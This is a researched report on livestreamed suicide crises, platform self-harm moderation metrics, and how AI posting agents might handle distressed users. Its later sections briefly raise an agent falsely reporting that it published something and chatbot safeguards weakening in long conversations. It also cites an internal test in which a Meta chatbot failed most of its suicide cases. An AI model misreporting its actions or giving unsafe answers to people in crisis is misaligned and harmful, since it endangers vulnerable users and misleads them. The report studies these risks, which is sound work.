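In May 2017, The Guardian revealed leaked guidance that told Facebook's moderators to let people who were attempting suicide keep streaming "as long as they are engaging with viewers", according to CBS News' *Facebook rules reportedly allow livestreaming of self-harm*. Experts had advised the company that this was safest for the person. Moderators had to remove the footage once nobody could help any longer, because of the risk of contagion, unless it was newsworthy. Facebook could not confirm that the documents were genuine, but an older version of Meta's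 public rule similarly cites expert advice against removing live videos of self-injury while relatives or the authorities can still help.

| Stage of the broadcast | Leaked guidance (2017) | Meta's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| The person says they intend to attempt suicide | Leave the stream up while they engage with viewers | Leave the stream up for as long as possible |
| The attempt begins | Leave the stream up while someone could still help | Stop the stream |
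| Afterwards | Remove the footage unless it is newsworthy | Remove the footage |

The main change is that Meta now stops the stream when the attempt begins, even if the person could still survive. It gives much the same reasons as the leaked guidance. The longer someone talks to a camera, the more time a friend or relative has to call for help, but viewers may suffer from what they see. Meta does not explain why it now gives more weight to viewers once an attempt has begun.

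The earlier cut-off means that a viewer on the phone to the emergency services can no longer tell them what is happening. However, viewers may have had hours to call by then, and the footage that follows is probably the most harmful to watch. It can also be hard to tell when a threat has become an attempt, since an attempt may begin off camera or before the broadcast.

Meta has also dropped the exception for newsworthy footage from this rule. An older version let adults view such footage behind a sensitivity screen.

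### What two hours of viewers could not do

In January 2017, a 14-year-old in Florida died after broadcasting on Facebook for about two hours. Scientific American's *Can Facebook's Machine-Learning Algorithms Accurately Predict Suicide?* reported that a friend saw the video and alerted the police, but help came too late. KFF Health News, quoting The Washington Post, adds that the officers had been given the wrong address. About 1,000 people watched, and some mocked the teenager, according to the journalist Meg Wagner.

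Facebook hoped viewers would report live broadcasts of suicidal crises, but a report may not be enough to bring help quickly. Viewers may know the person only by a username, and even a close friend may not know where the person is at the time. In May 2017, a teenager in Georgia survived a suicide attempt broadcast live to Facebook friends only. A friend and Facebook both reported it, but sheriff's deputies took 42 minutes to find the teenager, according to Government Technology. The deputies also had to make sure the video was not a prank.

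These delays still happen. *Gujarat tragedy*, by Stephen N R, reports that when a couple in India made an Instagram broadcast in October 2026, their relatives saw it and alerted the police, who could not reach the couple in time.

Many viewers also don't know how to help. A vice president of the Trevor Project, an American suicide prevention charity for LGBT young people, told CBS News in 2017 that people who saw someone in need on Facebook Live still found this complicated. Facebook had just extended its reporting tools to live video, so a viewer's report could bring the person streaming an offer of support without ending the stream.

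### How often viewers help

No platform appears to have published how often viewers of a live crisis call for help, or how often the person in crisis survives. In 2017, Government Technology noted that Facebook and other companies had not even said how many suicides or attempts people had broadcast. The leaked documents show 4,531 self-harm reports in two weeks of summer 2016 and 5,431 in a similar period in 2017, but CBS News does not say how many concerned live video.

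The best available evidence comes from China, and most of it concerns written messages and pictures posted during a crisis. *Dying online* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used news reports and surviving posts to reconstruct six cases on the social network Weibo. Four of the six people survived. All the crises lasted at least three hours, long enough for strangers to search for names, phone numbers and addresses. In one case, a woman in another city noticed the posts at midnight, called the police and kept phoning until she reached the person's friends and family. In another, a television presenter connected to the person on Weibo sent repeated messages of encouragement, and the person gave up the attempt.

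Other viewers made things worse by accusing people of wanting fame or urging them to die. One survivor said he had not known how to answer these messages. Ma and colleagues also found that friends and other peers noticed the posts sooner than parents did.

*A Psycholinguistic Analysis of Responses to Live-Stream Suicides on Social Media* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2019) sorts 7,212 comments left within 12 hours of the first suicidal post in four Weibo cases. Two-thirds offered support, 20% were negative, and 3% called for help. That small share may be enough, since one call to the police can save someone. People who phone the police also may not leave a comment.

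Three of the four people died. The survivor received the largest share of negative comments (43%), while about 80% of the comments to two of those who died were supportive. Four cases are too few to show what effect comments have, but they show that a supportive audience can't be relied on to prevent a death.

A much larger collection of cases seems more hopeful. *Epidemiological characteristics and behaviors of online broadcast suicidality in China* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) draws on news reports of 525 people who shared suicidal thoughts or attempts online as they happened. Of the 491 whose outcomes were reported, 85.5% had attempted suicide and survived, 8% had expressed suicidal thoughts without an attempt, and 6.5% had died. The researchers did not count how many survived because a viewer stepped in. More than half of the incidents took place on messaging apps, and only three involved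 video-sharing websites.

Three in four people died in one study, one in three in another and about one in fifteen in the largest. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their cases. Ma's team left out incidents covered by only one news story, and the 2019 study included only posts with many comments. Journalists may also prefer to report dramatic rescues, or may never hear about crises that passed quietly. None of the three figures is a reliable estimate of how often rescues succeed on live video.

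### Copies of a broadcast

In 2020, a 33-year-old American army veteran died during a broadcast on Facebook. More than 200 people were watching, some had tried to comfort him, and police had come to his building. His friend Josh Steen reported the stream two hours after it began and about half an hour before he died. Facebook replied almost two hours later that the video did not break its rules, according to the BBC's *Friend challenges Facebook over Ronnie McNutt suicide video*.

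Facebook removed the original the same day, but viewers had already copied it. Clips began to spread widely the next day, one of them with an invented story about the man's life. Steen found a copy on YouTube with more than 500,000 views, and thousands of others whose uploaders had misspelled the man's name to avoid detection. A parent in Australia told him their nine-year-old had seen the video on TikTok.

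Uploads to TikTok jumped about a week after the broadcast. A TikTok executive told a British parliamentary committee that groups on the dark web had planned to flood several platforms with the clip, NDTV reported. TikTok proposed to nine other platforms that they warn one another about such videos and share a bank of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let software recognise copies of a known file. Each company would then not have to find the same video separately, though people can alter a clip to make it harder to match.

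The case for leaving a stream up does not apply to copies. A friend watching live may be able to send help, but nobody who sees a clip a week later can help the person. People who opened the broadcast may have known the man, but the nine-year-old had no connection with him. A platform that leaves a stream running therefore also accepts a risk to people on other services, where it cannot control what happens to the recording.

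### Ending the stream early or keeping the person talking

In 2017, Facebook researcher Jennifer Guadagno defended leaving streams up, saying that "cutting off the stream too early could remove the opportunity" for the person to get help, Wagner reported. Ma and colleagues' cases give her argument some support. The researchers point out that people who take care to avoid discovery are at higher risk of dying by suicide, and that someone who broadcasts an attempt is doing the opposite. In many of the posts, the person still seemed torn between living and dying, so a conversation might have changed what they did.

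But a person can respond well to viewers and still die. In one of the six cases, a 19-year-old thanked people for their support and made plans for the next morning, then died the next day.

Steen argues for ending streams sooner. He says Facebook should have stopped his friend's broadcast at an earlier moment that clearly broke its rules. He accepts that his friend might still have died, but says there would have been no video of the death. His argument is strong on preventing the video but less persuasive on protecting his friend, because nobody knows what the man would have done if the stream had suddenly ended while people were trying to comfort him.

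Hostile viewers are another reason to end a stream, because the argument for keeping the person talking fails when the people they are talking to are encouraging the self-harm. In July 2026, a 13-year-old girl in Brazil died during a broadcast on Discord, a chat service. Investigators believe that viewers had urged her on for more than 45 minutes, and police arrested six people, five of them minors. Discord then suspended live streams and video calls in Brazil on the authorities' orders, according to Noviny.sk's *13-ročné dievča spáchalo počas živého vysielania samovraždu. Nabádali ju sledovatelia na Discorde* (2026).

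Whether a platform should leave a stream up depends partly on who is watching. If a friend is talking to the person and someone else is calling for help, ending the stream could be disastrous. If the viewers are strangers mocking the person, leaving it up prolongs the abuse and may produce a recording that spreads for years. A moderator often can't tell which is happening without reading the comments, which may contain both kindness and abuse.

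Either policy works only if someone at the company reviews the stream in time. Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that services with live streaming should make reports of imminent physical harm stand out and have human moderators available at all times. A faster review might have helped Steen's friend, whether the reviewer had stopped the stream or called for help.

A platform could also reduce the audience without ending the broadcast. It could hide the stream from strangers, stop new viewers from joining and leave it open to people who know the person. Meta's rule mentions only leaving a stream up or stopping it. Only friends could see the Georgia teenager's broadcast, and one of them reported it, so a small audience can be enough to get a report. Fewer viewers would probably also make fewer copies, though a single friend can still make one. The main drawback is that a stranger is sometimes the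 first person to act, like the woman who noticed the Weibo posts at midnight.

### Keeping contact without a public audience

An assistant that can operate a user's phone or browser might start a live stream for them, or send a series of updates, during a crisis. A broadcast helps by keeping the person in contact with someone who cares and by letting someone know they need help. An assistant can offer both in private, so Facebook's argument for letting such broadcasts continue doesn't necessarily favour starting one when the user asks.

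If a user in a suicidal crisis asks to go live, the assistant could offer to call a friend instead and keep talking to the user until the friend answers. It could also ask to include the user's address in a message, which would avoid the kind of search that delayed help in Georgia. A phone call may be better than a video call, because a friend on video could still see an attempt.

Some research on help offered in person supports this. Cliffe, Katsampa and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt*, interviewed 28 people whom a bystander had tried to help in a public place. The interviewees wanted a gentle approach that didn't draw more attention to them. They also described hiding their feelings and intentions, as an assistant's user might. People who broadcast a crisis may want more attention than these interviewees did, and none of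 the studies described here compared private contact with a broadcast.

A user with nobody to call loses more if the assistant doesn't start the stream, because a stranger might have noticed it. The assistant can suggest a crisis line, which has no audience. A written post is also possible and may bring help without live video. In December 2026, Indian police found a 26-year-old man alive after learning of a video he had posted overnight, in which he hinted that he would soon end his life, according to IANS's *Noida youth livestreams suicide video on Instagram, cops rescue him on time* (2026). The headline calls it a livestream, but the article describes a posted video.

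When a user posts a series of updates, an assistant should read each new one together with the earlier ones, and ask again how the user is even if it has already asked. One person in Ma and colleagues' study posted 44 messages in an hour and a half. An assistant that checked each message separately might find nothing alarming in most of them, but the number of messages and how they changed could show that the person was getting worse.

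Scheduled updates could also lead friends to put off calling for help. Friends who see a new message every half hour will assume that the person is awake and able to write, but the assistant could keep sending messages written in advance after the user has stopped responding. During a crisis, the assistant should send each update only if the user confirms it just before it goes out.

Meta stops a stream when an attempt begins because other people are watching, a reason that doesn't apply to a user's private conversation with an assistant. Ending the conversation at that point would cut the user off without protecting any viewers. The assistant can decline to start a public stream and still keep talking to the user, urging them to call the emergency services and helping them tell someone where they are.

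## What platforms measured and what they left unmeasured

Platforms publish detailed figures on how much self-harm content they remove, but almost nothing about what happens to the people who posted or saw it. Campaigners, researchers and courts have made more evidence public, some of it against the companies' wishes. Most of this evidence also concerns what people see, so the effects of the platforms' tools remain largely unknown.

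### The usual measures

For self-harm content, Meta reports prevalence, the number of items it acted on, the proactive rate, and how many items it restored after users appealed. It also publishes its enforcement precision for all topics combined. Companies sometimes announce how often they have contacted emergency services.

| Measure | How a company calculates it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
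| Items acted on | Number of posts, photos, videos or comments it removes, hides or screens | Items it missed |
| Proactive rate | Items it found before a user report ÷ all items acted on | Items it missed |
| Prevalence | Views of content that breaks the rules ÷ all views | Who saw the content, and any harm from permitted posts |
| Appeals upheld | Decisions it reversed on appeal ÷ decisions users appealed | Mistakes nobody appealed |
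| Enforcement precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | Harmful posts it left up |
| Emergency referrals | Number of cases it passed to emergency services | What happened to the person |

Meta's figures don't quite give the share of appeals upheld, because the restored items include mistakes that Meta found itself.

The proactive rate is easy to misread. Suppose software finds 90 posts and users report another 10, which gives a rate of 90%. If users then stop reporting because they think nobody responds, the rate rises to 100%, even though the platform acts on fewer posts. The rate also excludes posts the platform missed, so it would have been 90% at first whether the platform had missed ten posts or ten thousand.

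### Instagram's figures for 2019

In October 2019, Mosseri announced that Instagram had removed, hidden or screened more than 834,000 items in the three months after it banned graphic images of self-harm. Instagram had found more than 77% of them before anyone reported them.

Mosseri described this as progress because Instagram had acted on twice as much content as before. But the ban had also widened the range of content that Instagram acted on, so the total could have risen even if its software had not improved. The total also counts a graphic photograph that Instagram removed within a minute the same as a picture of healed scars that it screened after a thousand people had seen it. Neither the 834,000 nor the 77% shows whether a viewer avoided harm, or whether anyone whose post Instagram removed found help or stopped asking for it.

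In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*, Rosen (2019) gave almost the same figures for April to June, with 835,000 items and a proactive rate of 77.8%. However, Rosen wrote that Instagram had "removed" all of the items. If these are the same items, some of the posts Rosen called removed were still visible behind a screen.

Prevalence comes closer to what viewers experience. Meta estimates it by checking a sample of views, but it found so little self-harm content that it could give only an upper limit, 0.04% of views for July to September 2019. For example, a company that checks 7,500 randomly chosen views and finds no violations can be 95% confident that prevalence is below about 0.04%.

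That limit still allows a good deal of exposure. At a prevalence of 0.04%, someone who looks at 300 posts a day would see one that breaks the self-harm rules about every eight days. Prevalence is also an average over all views, so it would be the same whether ten thousand people each saw one such post or a hundred vulnerable people each saw a hundred.

### Facebook's emergency referrals

In November 2017, Rosen wrote that Facebook's detection software had led to more than 100 wellness checks in the previous month. A year later, Zuckerberg said the company had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people worldwide over twelve months, according to The Blaze's *Facebook's suicide prevention methods met with mix of praise and scrutiny*. That is nearly 300 a month, but Facebook had since extended the software to more countries.

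The total doesn't show how many of these people were in danger or would have received help anyway. Sometimes the benefit is fairly clear. In one South Carolina case, two people had phoned the police about a man in crisis but could not say where he was, and Facebook supplied his phone's location. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the other cases were like this one. Meta now says its referrals "have saved lives" but gives no total.

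### Transparency reports up to 2026

Meta acted on about 845,000 self-harm items on Instagram in the third quarter of 2019 and 5.8 million in the first quarter of 2024. Its total for Facebook rose from 2.5 million to 7.1 million over the same period. Better software, wider rules, more users and more harmful posts would all raise these totals, so the growth could be a good or a bad sign.

The proactive rate is already so close to 100% that it can hardly show whether a new tool has improved anything. Meta (2024) reported a rate of 99.9% for self-harm content on Facebook in India in April 2024. TikTok's rate for all topics was 99.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos*.

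Snap's *Transparency Report* (2024) shows how a policy change can alter enforcement totals. In the first half of 2024, the number of times Snapchat acted against users after a report about self-harm or suicide fell by about 80%. Snap had started sending people support resources, in suitable cases, instead of penalising them. Someone who looked only at the total would have thought the company was doing much less.

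Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 54,023 actions over self-harm or suicide in the second half of 2025. Snap's own tools found 27% of these cases. That is far below Meta's proactive rate, but people use Snapchat largely for private messages, where a company may learn of problems mainly through reports from people in the conversation. Snap estimated that 1.5 in every million views were of content that broke its self-harm rules. Its staff shared suicide resources 38,503 times, but the report does not include how many people opened them or contacted a service.

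Users appealed 185 times after Snap locked their accounts over self-harm, and seven got their accounts back. The low number of appeals could mean that Snap made few mistakes, or that people in crisis don't have the energy to appeal.

Meta's newest measure is more useful because it counts the company's own errors. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) defined enforcement precision as the share of removals that were correct. Meta reported precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. The error rate for self-harm posts could be quite different, since reviewers often need context to tell a recovery story from a post that encourages self-harm.

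A change in how reviewers label posts can look like a change in the posts themselves. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to new training for reviewers. Meta also said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models both search for harmful posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same coded posts, which would make prevalence seem lower than it is.

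### Checking the companies' numbers

Meta paid the accounting firm EY to audit its figures for the last quarter of 2021. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY concluded that the figures had been calculated fairly according to Meta's own criteria. The audit was worth doing, since Rosen had admitted in 2019 that a logging error had made several earlier totals wrong. But EY did not assess whether removing the posts had helped anyone.

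The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to log every moderation decision in a public database. Molly Rose Foundation's *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?* (2025) analysed more than 12 million of the logged decisions about self-harm, a category that includes eating disorders. The foundation, a British charity set up after Molly Russell's death, campaigns for stricter regulation.

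Pinterest made 74% of the decisions and TikTok 24%, while Instagram and Facebook each made about 1%. The foundation compared the database with Meta's voluntary reports for the first quarter of 2024. If Instagram's 5.8 million items had come evenly from its users around the world, about 464,000 would have come from the EU, but Instagram logged only 39,868 in the database. Facebook logged 54,148, or 7.6% of the expected number.

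The foundation accepted that Meta might have made errors or counted "action" differently in the two places. The foundation also assumed that the posts came evenly from all users, which is doubtful. Facebook acted on 1.7 million self-harm items in India in April 2024. If the previous three months were similar, India accounted for about 5 million of Facebook's 7.1 million. The EU has roughly a tenth of users, and a tenth of the remaining 2 million would be about 200,000, nearly four times what Facebook logged. So uneven posting may explain much of Facebook's gap but probably not all of it.

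The database also shows why a company should measure both speed and reach. TikTok made 94% of its decisions on the day the content appeared, and Pinterest made only 19%. Nearly a quarter of Pinterest's decisions concerned content that had been online for at least a year. Yet Pinterest said it acted on 75% of the harmful content before anyone had seen it. If only speed is measured, a company that removes old posts that nobody has seen will look slow even if it is protecting people well.

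### Tests with teenage accounts

Outside researchers can't see a platform's records, so many of them open accounts as teenagers and note what the platform shows them. Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) used accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl in Britain. The researchers first looked at suicide, self-harm and depression content, then watched 300 recommended videos on Instagram and 342 on TikTok. They classified 97% of the Instagram videos and 96% of the TikTok ones as likely to be harmful.

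These percentages describe what the platforms recommended to an account that had already shown an interest in the subject. They don't describe an ordinary teenager's feed, and the foundation did not claim they did. They are still a serious concern, because a vulnerable teenager might show the same interest. The researchers also counted videos about intense hopelessness that they thought would be harmful in large amounts, and some of these could be distressed posts that platforms deliberately allow.

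Amnesty International (2025) ran a similar test on TikTok in France. Its teenage test accounts engaged with mental health content, and within three to four hours TikTok was showing them videos that romanticised suicide.

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested Instagram's safety tools rather than its recommendations. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, ran the tests with academics and child safety groups. They judged 30 of 47 tools ineffective or no longer available, nine helpful but limited, and eight fully working, according to the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*. Parents who blame social media for their children's deaths founded two of the groups behind the report, Daily Sabah noted. Laura Edelson, a professor at Northeastern University, oversaw a review of the findings.

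Meta had said that Instagram asks teenagers to reconsider hurtful comments before posting them, but WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says* reported that no warning appeared when a tester wrote an insult urging someone to die by suicide. The testers left out two tools because checking them would have meant uploading harmful content.

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a general defence of the company's record, listed tools Meta had introduced since 2017, including support for people searching for self-harm content. The testers' results show that a listed tool may not work. Even a tool that passes the test may not reduce harm, and Béjar told Tech Policy Press that companies also need to assess harm as teenagers experience it.

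### What teenagers say they see

The Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,825 British pupils aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. In the previous week, 34% had seen what the foundation calls high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders. In a summer 2025 survey, before the Act's child protection codes took effect, the figure was 37%.

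The foundation concluded that the Act had largely failed to reduce exposure. That may be right, but surveys before and after the law can't show what would have happened without it, and different research companies ran the two surveys. The result also depends on a broad definition of high-risk content. The most common kind, which 22% of pupils had seen, was about feeling hopeless, despairing or suicidal. Many distressed posts would fit that description, so a platform could reduce the percentage by hiding posts by people who are asking for help.

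Meta had asked its users similar questions but did not publish the answers. In a 2021 survey, about 8% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. The figure became public in February 2026 through a lawsuit in California, according to Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026). Mosseri had testified that the company does not generally share survey results and that such surveys are "notoriously problematic". A Meta spokesman said the survey recorded what users reported and was not a review of posts.

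Both men have a point about self-reports, but the survey does not contradict Meta's low prevalence figures. Someone who looks at 300 posts a day sees 2,100 in a week. If 0.004% of views showed self-harm, about 8% of these users would see it at least once that week. The survey shows how many people come across this content, which prevalence does not measure.

By February 2026 Meta was on trial in two American cases over harm to children (Ortutay, 2026). In the New Mexico case, an Instagram data scientist testified that content banned under any of Meta's rules made up 0.35% of what teenagers saw. *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram* (Dinzeo, 2026) described jurors asking why teenagers still saw it. At that rate, a teenager who views 300 posts a day would see about one banned post daily.

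The New Mexico documents also included an internal test in which a Meta chatbot failed 54.8% of the cases about suicide and self-harm, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Companies usually write such test cases to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the chatbot fails in ordinary conversations. The test does show that a company can measure mistakes before users encounter them, and that the results may stay private unless a court releases them.

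### What regulators found

According to TechYes, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it confusing for users to report illegal content and challenge decisions, and that Meta and TikTok made it burdensome for researchers to get public data. Both companies can contest the findings, and could face fines of up to 6% of their annual worldwide revenue.

If the Commission is right about reporting, some of Meta's figures look better than they should. When people give up on a confusing form, Meta receives fewer reports, which raises its proactive rate, and when people can't work out how to appeal, mistakes go uncorrected. Many decisions change when users have a workable way to object. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions across all topics in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years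 to challenge*.

Singapore's regulator has also looked at user reports. After the regulator's 2024 assessment, Meta said in its *2024-2025 Annual Online Safety Report for Instagram* (2025) that it was working to handle user reports better. In Britain, Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson (2026) carried out interviews commissioned by Ofcom with adults about self-harm and suicide content for *Exploring Adults’ Engagement with Suicide, Self-Harm, and Eating Disorder Content Online*. Interviews can explain why people look at such content, but a regulator needs other evidence to tell whether a platform's tool reduces harm.

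### What a sound evaluation would need

To find out whether a tool helps, a company has to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. The simplest way is to choose at random who gets it first. If the company wants everyone to have the tool eventually, it can introduce the tool region by region in random order and compare each region with those still waiting. Everyone should get the ordinary helpline information in the meantime.

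Randomizing by region or school is better than randomizing by individual for measuring effects on viewers. If a platform blurred posts by half the pupils in a school, their classmates would see both blurred and unblurred posts, and nobody could separate the effects of the two.

Facebook accidentally came close to a staggered rollout, because its detection software reached other countries months after the United States and was not introduced in the EU. Comparing these places would give weaker evidence than a rollout in random order, because countries differ in many other ways, but it would be more informative than a worldwide total.

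The evaluation should ask people who posted whether someone helped them, whether they have harmed themselves since, and whether they still feel able to tell others. It should also ask viewers how the post affected them and whether they contacted its author. One survey the next day and another after three months would show whether a benefit lasts. The researchers need to follow up with people who don't answer, since those people may be doing worst.

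Outside researchers should be able to check the analysis. They could work on the records inside a secure system, without copying anyone's posts out of it, and link the records to hospital records for participants who agree. They should publish their main outcome and method before they see the results, so that the company can't choose whichever measure improved.

### Why deaths are too rare to count

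Preventing suicide is the main aim of many of these tools, but few trials could detect a change in deaths. Suppose a tool reduced a bad outcome by a fifth, which would be an impressive result. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates below are illustrative, apart from the first, which is about the yearly suicide rate in the general population.

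| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year, general population | 0.01% | 0.008% | 3.5 million |
| Suicide within a year, very high-risk group | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Self-harm within three months | 20% | 16% | 1,440 |
| Suicidal thoughts after three months | 40% | 32% | 560 |

A general-population trial with 1,000 people in each group would probably record no deaths. The required number of participants also grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. If half of the people who would benefit ignore the prompt, the trial needs about four times as many participants.

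A large platform could enrol seven million people but would often not know who had died, because an account can become inactive for many reasons. National statistics can't fill the gap either. Meta says someone dies by suicide every 40 seconds, which comes to about 788,000 deaths a year. Even if each of Facebook's 3,500 referrals had prevented a death, the world total would have fallen by less than half a percent.

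Trials therefore have to measure mainly self-harm, suicidal thoughts and contact with helpers. These matter in themselves, but a tool that reduces suicidal thoughts may not reduce deaths by the same amount. Companies should still record every death and serious injury they learn of and combine results across trials.

### What the maker of a posting assistant should record

An assistant's maker can start measuring before it has millions of users. It can also ask people how they are, which Facebook could not easily do through a removal notice. The maker should record at least the following, with the user's permission for anything beyond basic counts.

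| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| What happened to each distressed draft: published, edited, sent to one person, saved or dropped | What the assistant's response led to |
| A sample of drafts that raised no concern | Dangerous drafts the assistant missed |
| Whether someone who could help replied, and how soon | Whether the user reached anyone |
| How the user was the next day and three months later, including any self-harm | Whether a benefit lasted |
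| Whether the user felt judged or became less willing to confide | Harm from the assistant's own response |
| How willing recipients felt after reading the message | Effects on friends and other readers |
| Every alert to a contact or emergency service, and what they found | False alarms, delays and harmful visits |

At the earlier illustration's rate of 100 dangerous drafts in a million, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. Reviewers looking for dangerous drafts that the software missed should therefore take more of their sample from drafts it was unsure about, and correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the total missed.

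The assistant's maker should count an abandoned draft as a good outcome only if the user says it was, since the user may have opened the app and posted the same words without the assistant.

Such records would be among the most sensitive a company could hold. The maker can store the answers apart from the conversations, keep only a category when the full text isn't needed, and delete both after a fixed period. It should also keep them away from advertising and product teams, because people may stop answering honestly if they suspect their answers have another use.

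## How an assistant could handle requests to post

Companies already offer assistants that can send messages and act in users' accounts. The companies' published rules describe how an assistant should talk to someone in distress and, separately, how it should take actions such as sending email. They do not cover what it should do when a distressed user asks it to publish something.

### Agents that can send messages

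OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) explains that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot has no assigned work, it uses read-only tools to look through the connected apps for ways to help. One early tester's Dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after the tester approved. In October, OpenAI was introducing Dots on its Pro and Business Premium plans and testing them with Enterprise customers.

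OpenAI promotes Dots for tasks such as scheduling meetings, travel and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A Dot with a browser and a user's login could presumably also publish a post by typing it into a website. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists permissions and approvals among the controls, and users can also set "Custom Rules". Someone who knows that their bad nights pass might set a rule that nothing goes out before morning without a second confirmation.

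*Meta Muse uses human staff for some functions* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, can make phone calls for its users, and that Meta passes some of these calls to its own staff. A user who asks Muse to ring a friend and say they aren't coping may not expect a Meta employee to make the call. A person might handle the call better than software, but the user should know beforehand who will hear the message. Bell reported that Meta also plans to prompt Instagram users to sort through their saved content with Muse, a task that doesn't involve publishing.

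Even if distressed requests are rare, a popular agent will receive some. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). At that rate, an agent with ten million weekly users would have 15,000 such users a week. The number of distressed requests to post could be much lower, because people may confide less in an agent they use for tasks like invoicing, and most would not ask it to post.

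### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid using its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. People who post about their own despair usually do neither, so the ban covers few such posts.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. A model must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should tell a user who expresses thoughts of self-harm that they are not alone, and point them to help. It should respond in the same way to indirect remarks, such as a suggestion that everyone would be better off without the user. It should never change the subject or end the conversation.

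In the same document, OpenAI classes sending email as a side effect that a model should control, and prefers steps that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user wants a summary of customer feedback posted on a public blog, and the approved response includes showing the user the draft before publishing it. The model may not contact other people on its own initiative, so it can advise a user who is having trouble with a peer but must not message the peer itself. OpenAI also rejects a reply in which the assistant contacts the police for a frightened user, because that would be overstepping.

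An assistant that followed all these rules would respond kindly, show the draft and contact nobody without permission. The rules don't settle what it should do once the user approves the draft. Publishing a farewell message arguably enables self-harm, because the message may be part of preparing for an attempt. But OpenAI also wants models to respect the user's final decisions, and posting a message that asks friends for help would hardly count as enabling self-harm.

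For requests that might be illicit, OpenAI tells models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. People can give whichever answer gets them what they want. An assistant's questions about a draft that shows distress have the same weakness if the user sees them as a test to pass. "Who do you hope will read this?" is better than "Are you going to hurt yourself, because then I can't post it?" The assistant still needs to ask about suicide when there is reason to, but users should not have to deny being suicidal in order to post.

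OpenAI also lets models translate or reformat some sensitive text that a user supplies, but this exception covers information, not actions. So even if a model may correct the spelling in a despairing paragraph, the exception doesn't settle whether the model should publish it.

Anthropic's rules are less specific about posting but clearer about honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. *Protecting well being of users* adds that Claude should respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI.

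*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares the companies' published approaches to self-harm as of February 2026. The last column of the table is an inference about what each approach might mean for a posting request.

| Company | Approach to conversations about self-harm | Possible effect on a request to post |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Software detects the subject and triggers a crisis banner | The user sees the banner, and Claude still has to decide about the post |
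| Google | Gemini redirects high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing | The request probably goes no further |
| Meta | Supplies safety software that developers can use to block responses encouraging self-harm | Depends on what each developer chooses |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT acknowledges feelings, suggests calming exercises and gives helplines | The user can keep discussing the draft |

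These approaches predate Dots and Muse, and a company may use different rules for its agent. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that immediately ending a conversation and displaying a crisis number may not be adequate support by clinical standards. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one provider connects the person directly to the next. Research has found this much more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether a chatbot could do the same. A posting assistant might come closer than most chatbots because it can message a friend and stay with the user until the friend answers, but this still falls well short of a handoff between clinicians.

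In April 2026, OpenAI still did not seem to refer self-harm cases to the police. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions police referrals only for imminent and credible threats to other people.

### No published test of this situation

No published safety test seems to have included a request for an agent to post its user's own distressed message. Research on chatbots and suicide has mostly examined their replies, but a model that replies well could still publish something it shouldn't, or falsely report that it had published something.

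Short test conversations could also make an agent look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. The model might suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. An agent that works for someone for weeks would need tests of similar length.

Researchers could test an agent with mock accounts in which the same despairing sentence appears in several settings, such as a song lyric, an old diary entry and a message written during a crisis. Reviewers would check whether the agent told these settings apart, what it published, whom it contacted and whether it described its actions truthfully.

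### Chatbot laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content for users. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must report the number of referrals each year.

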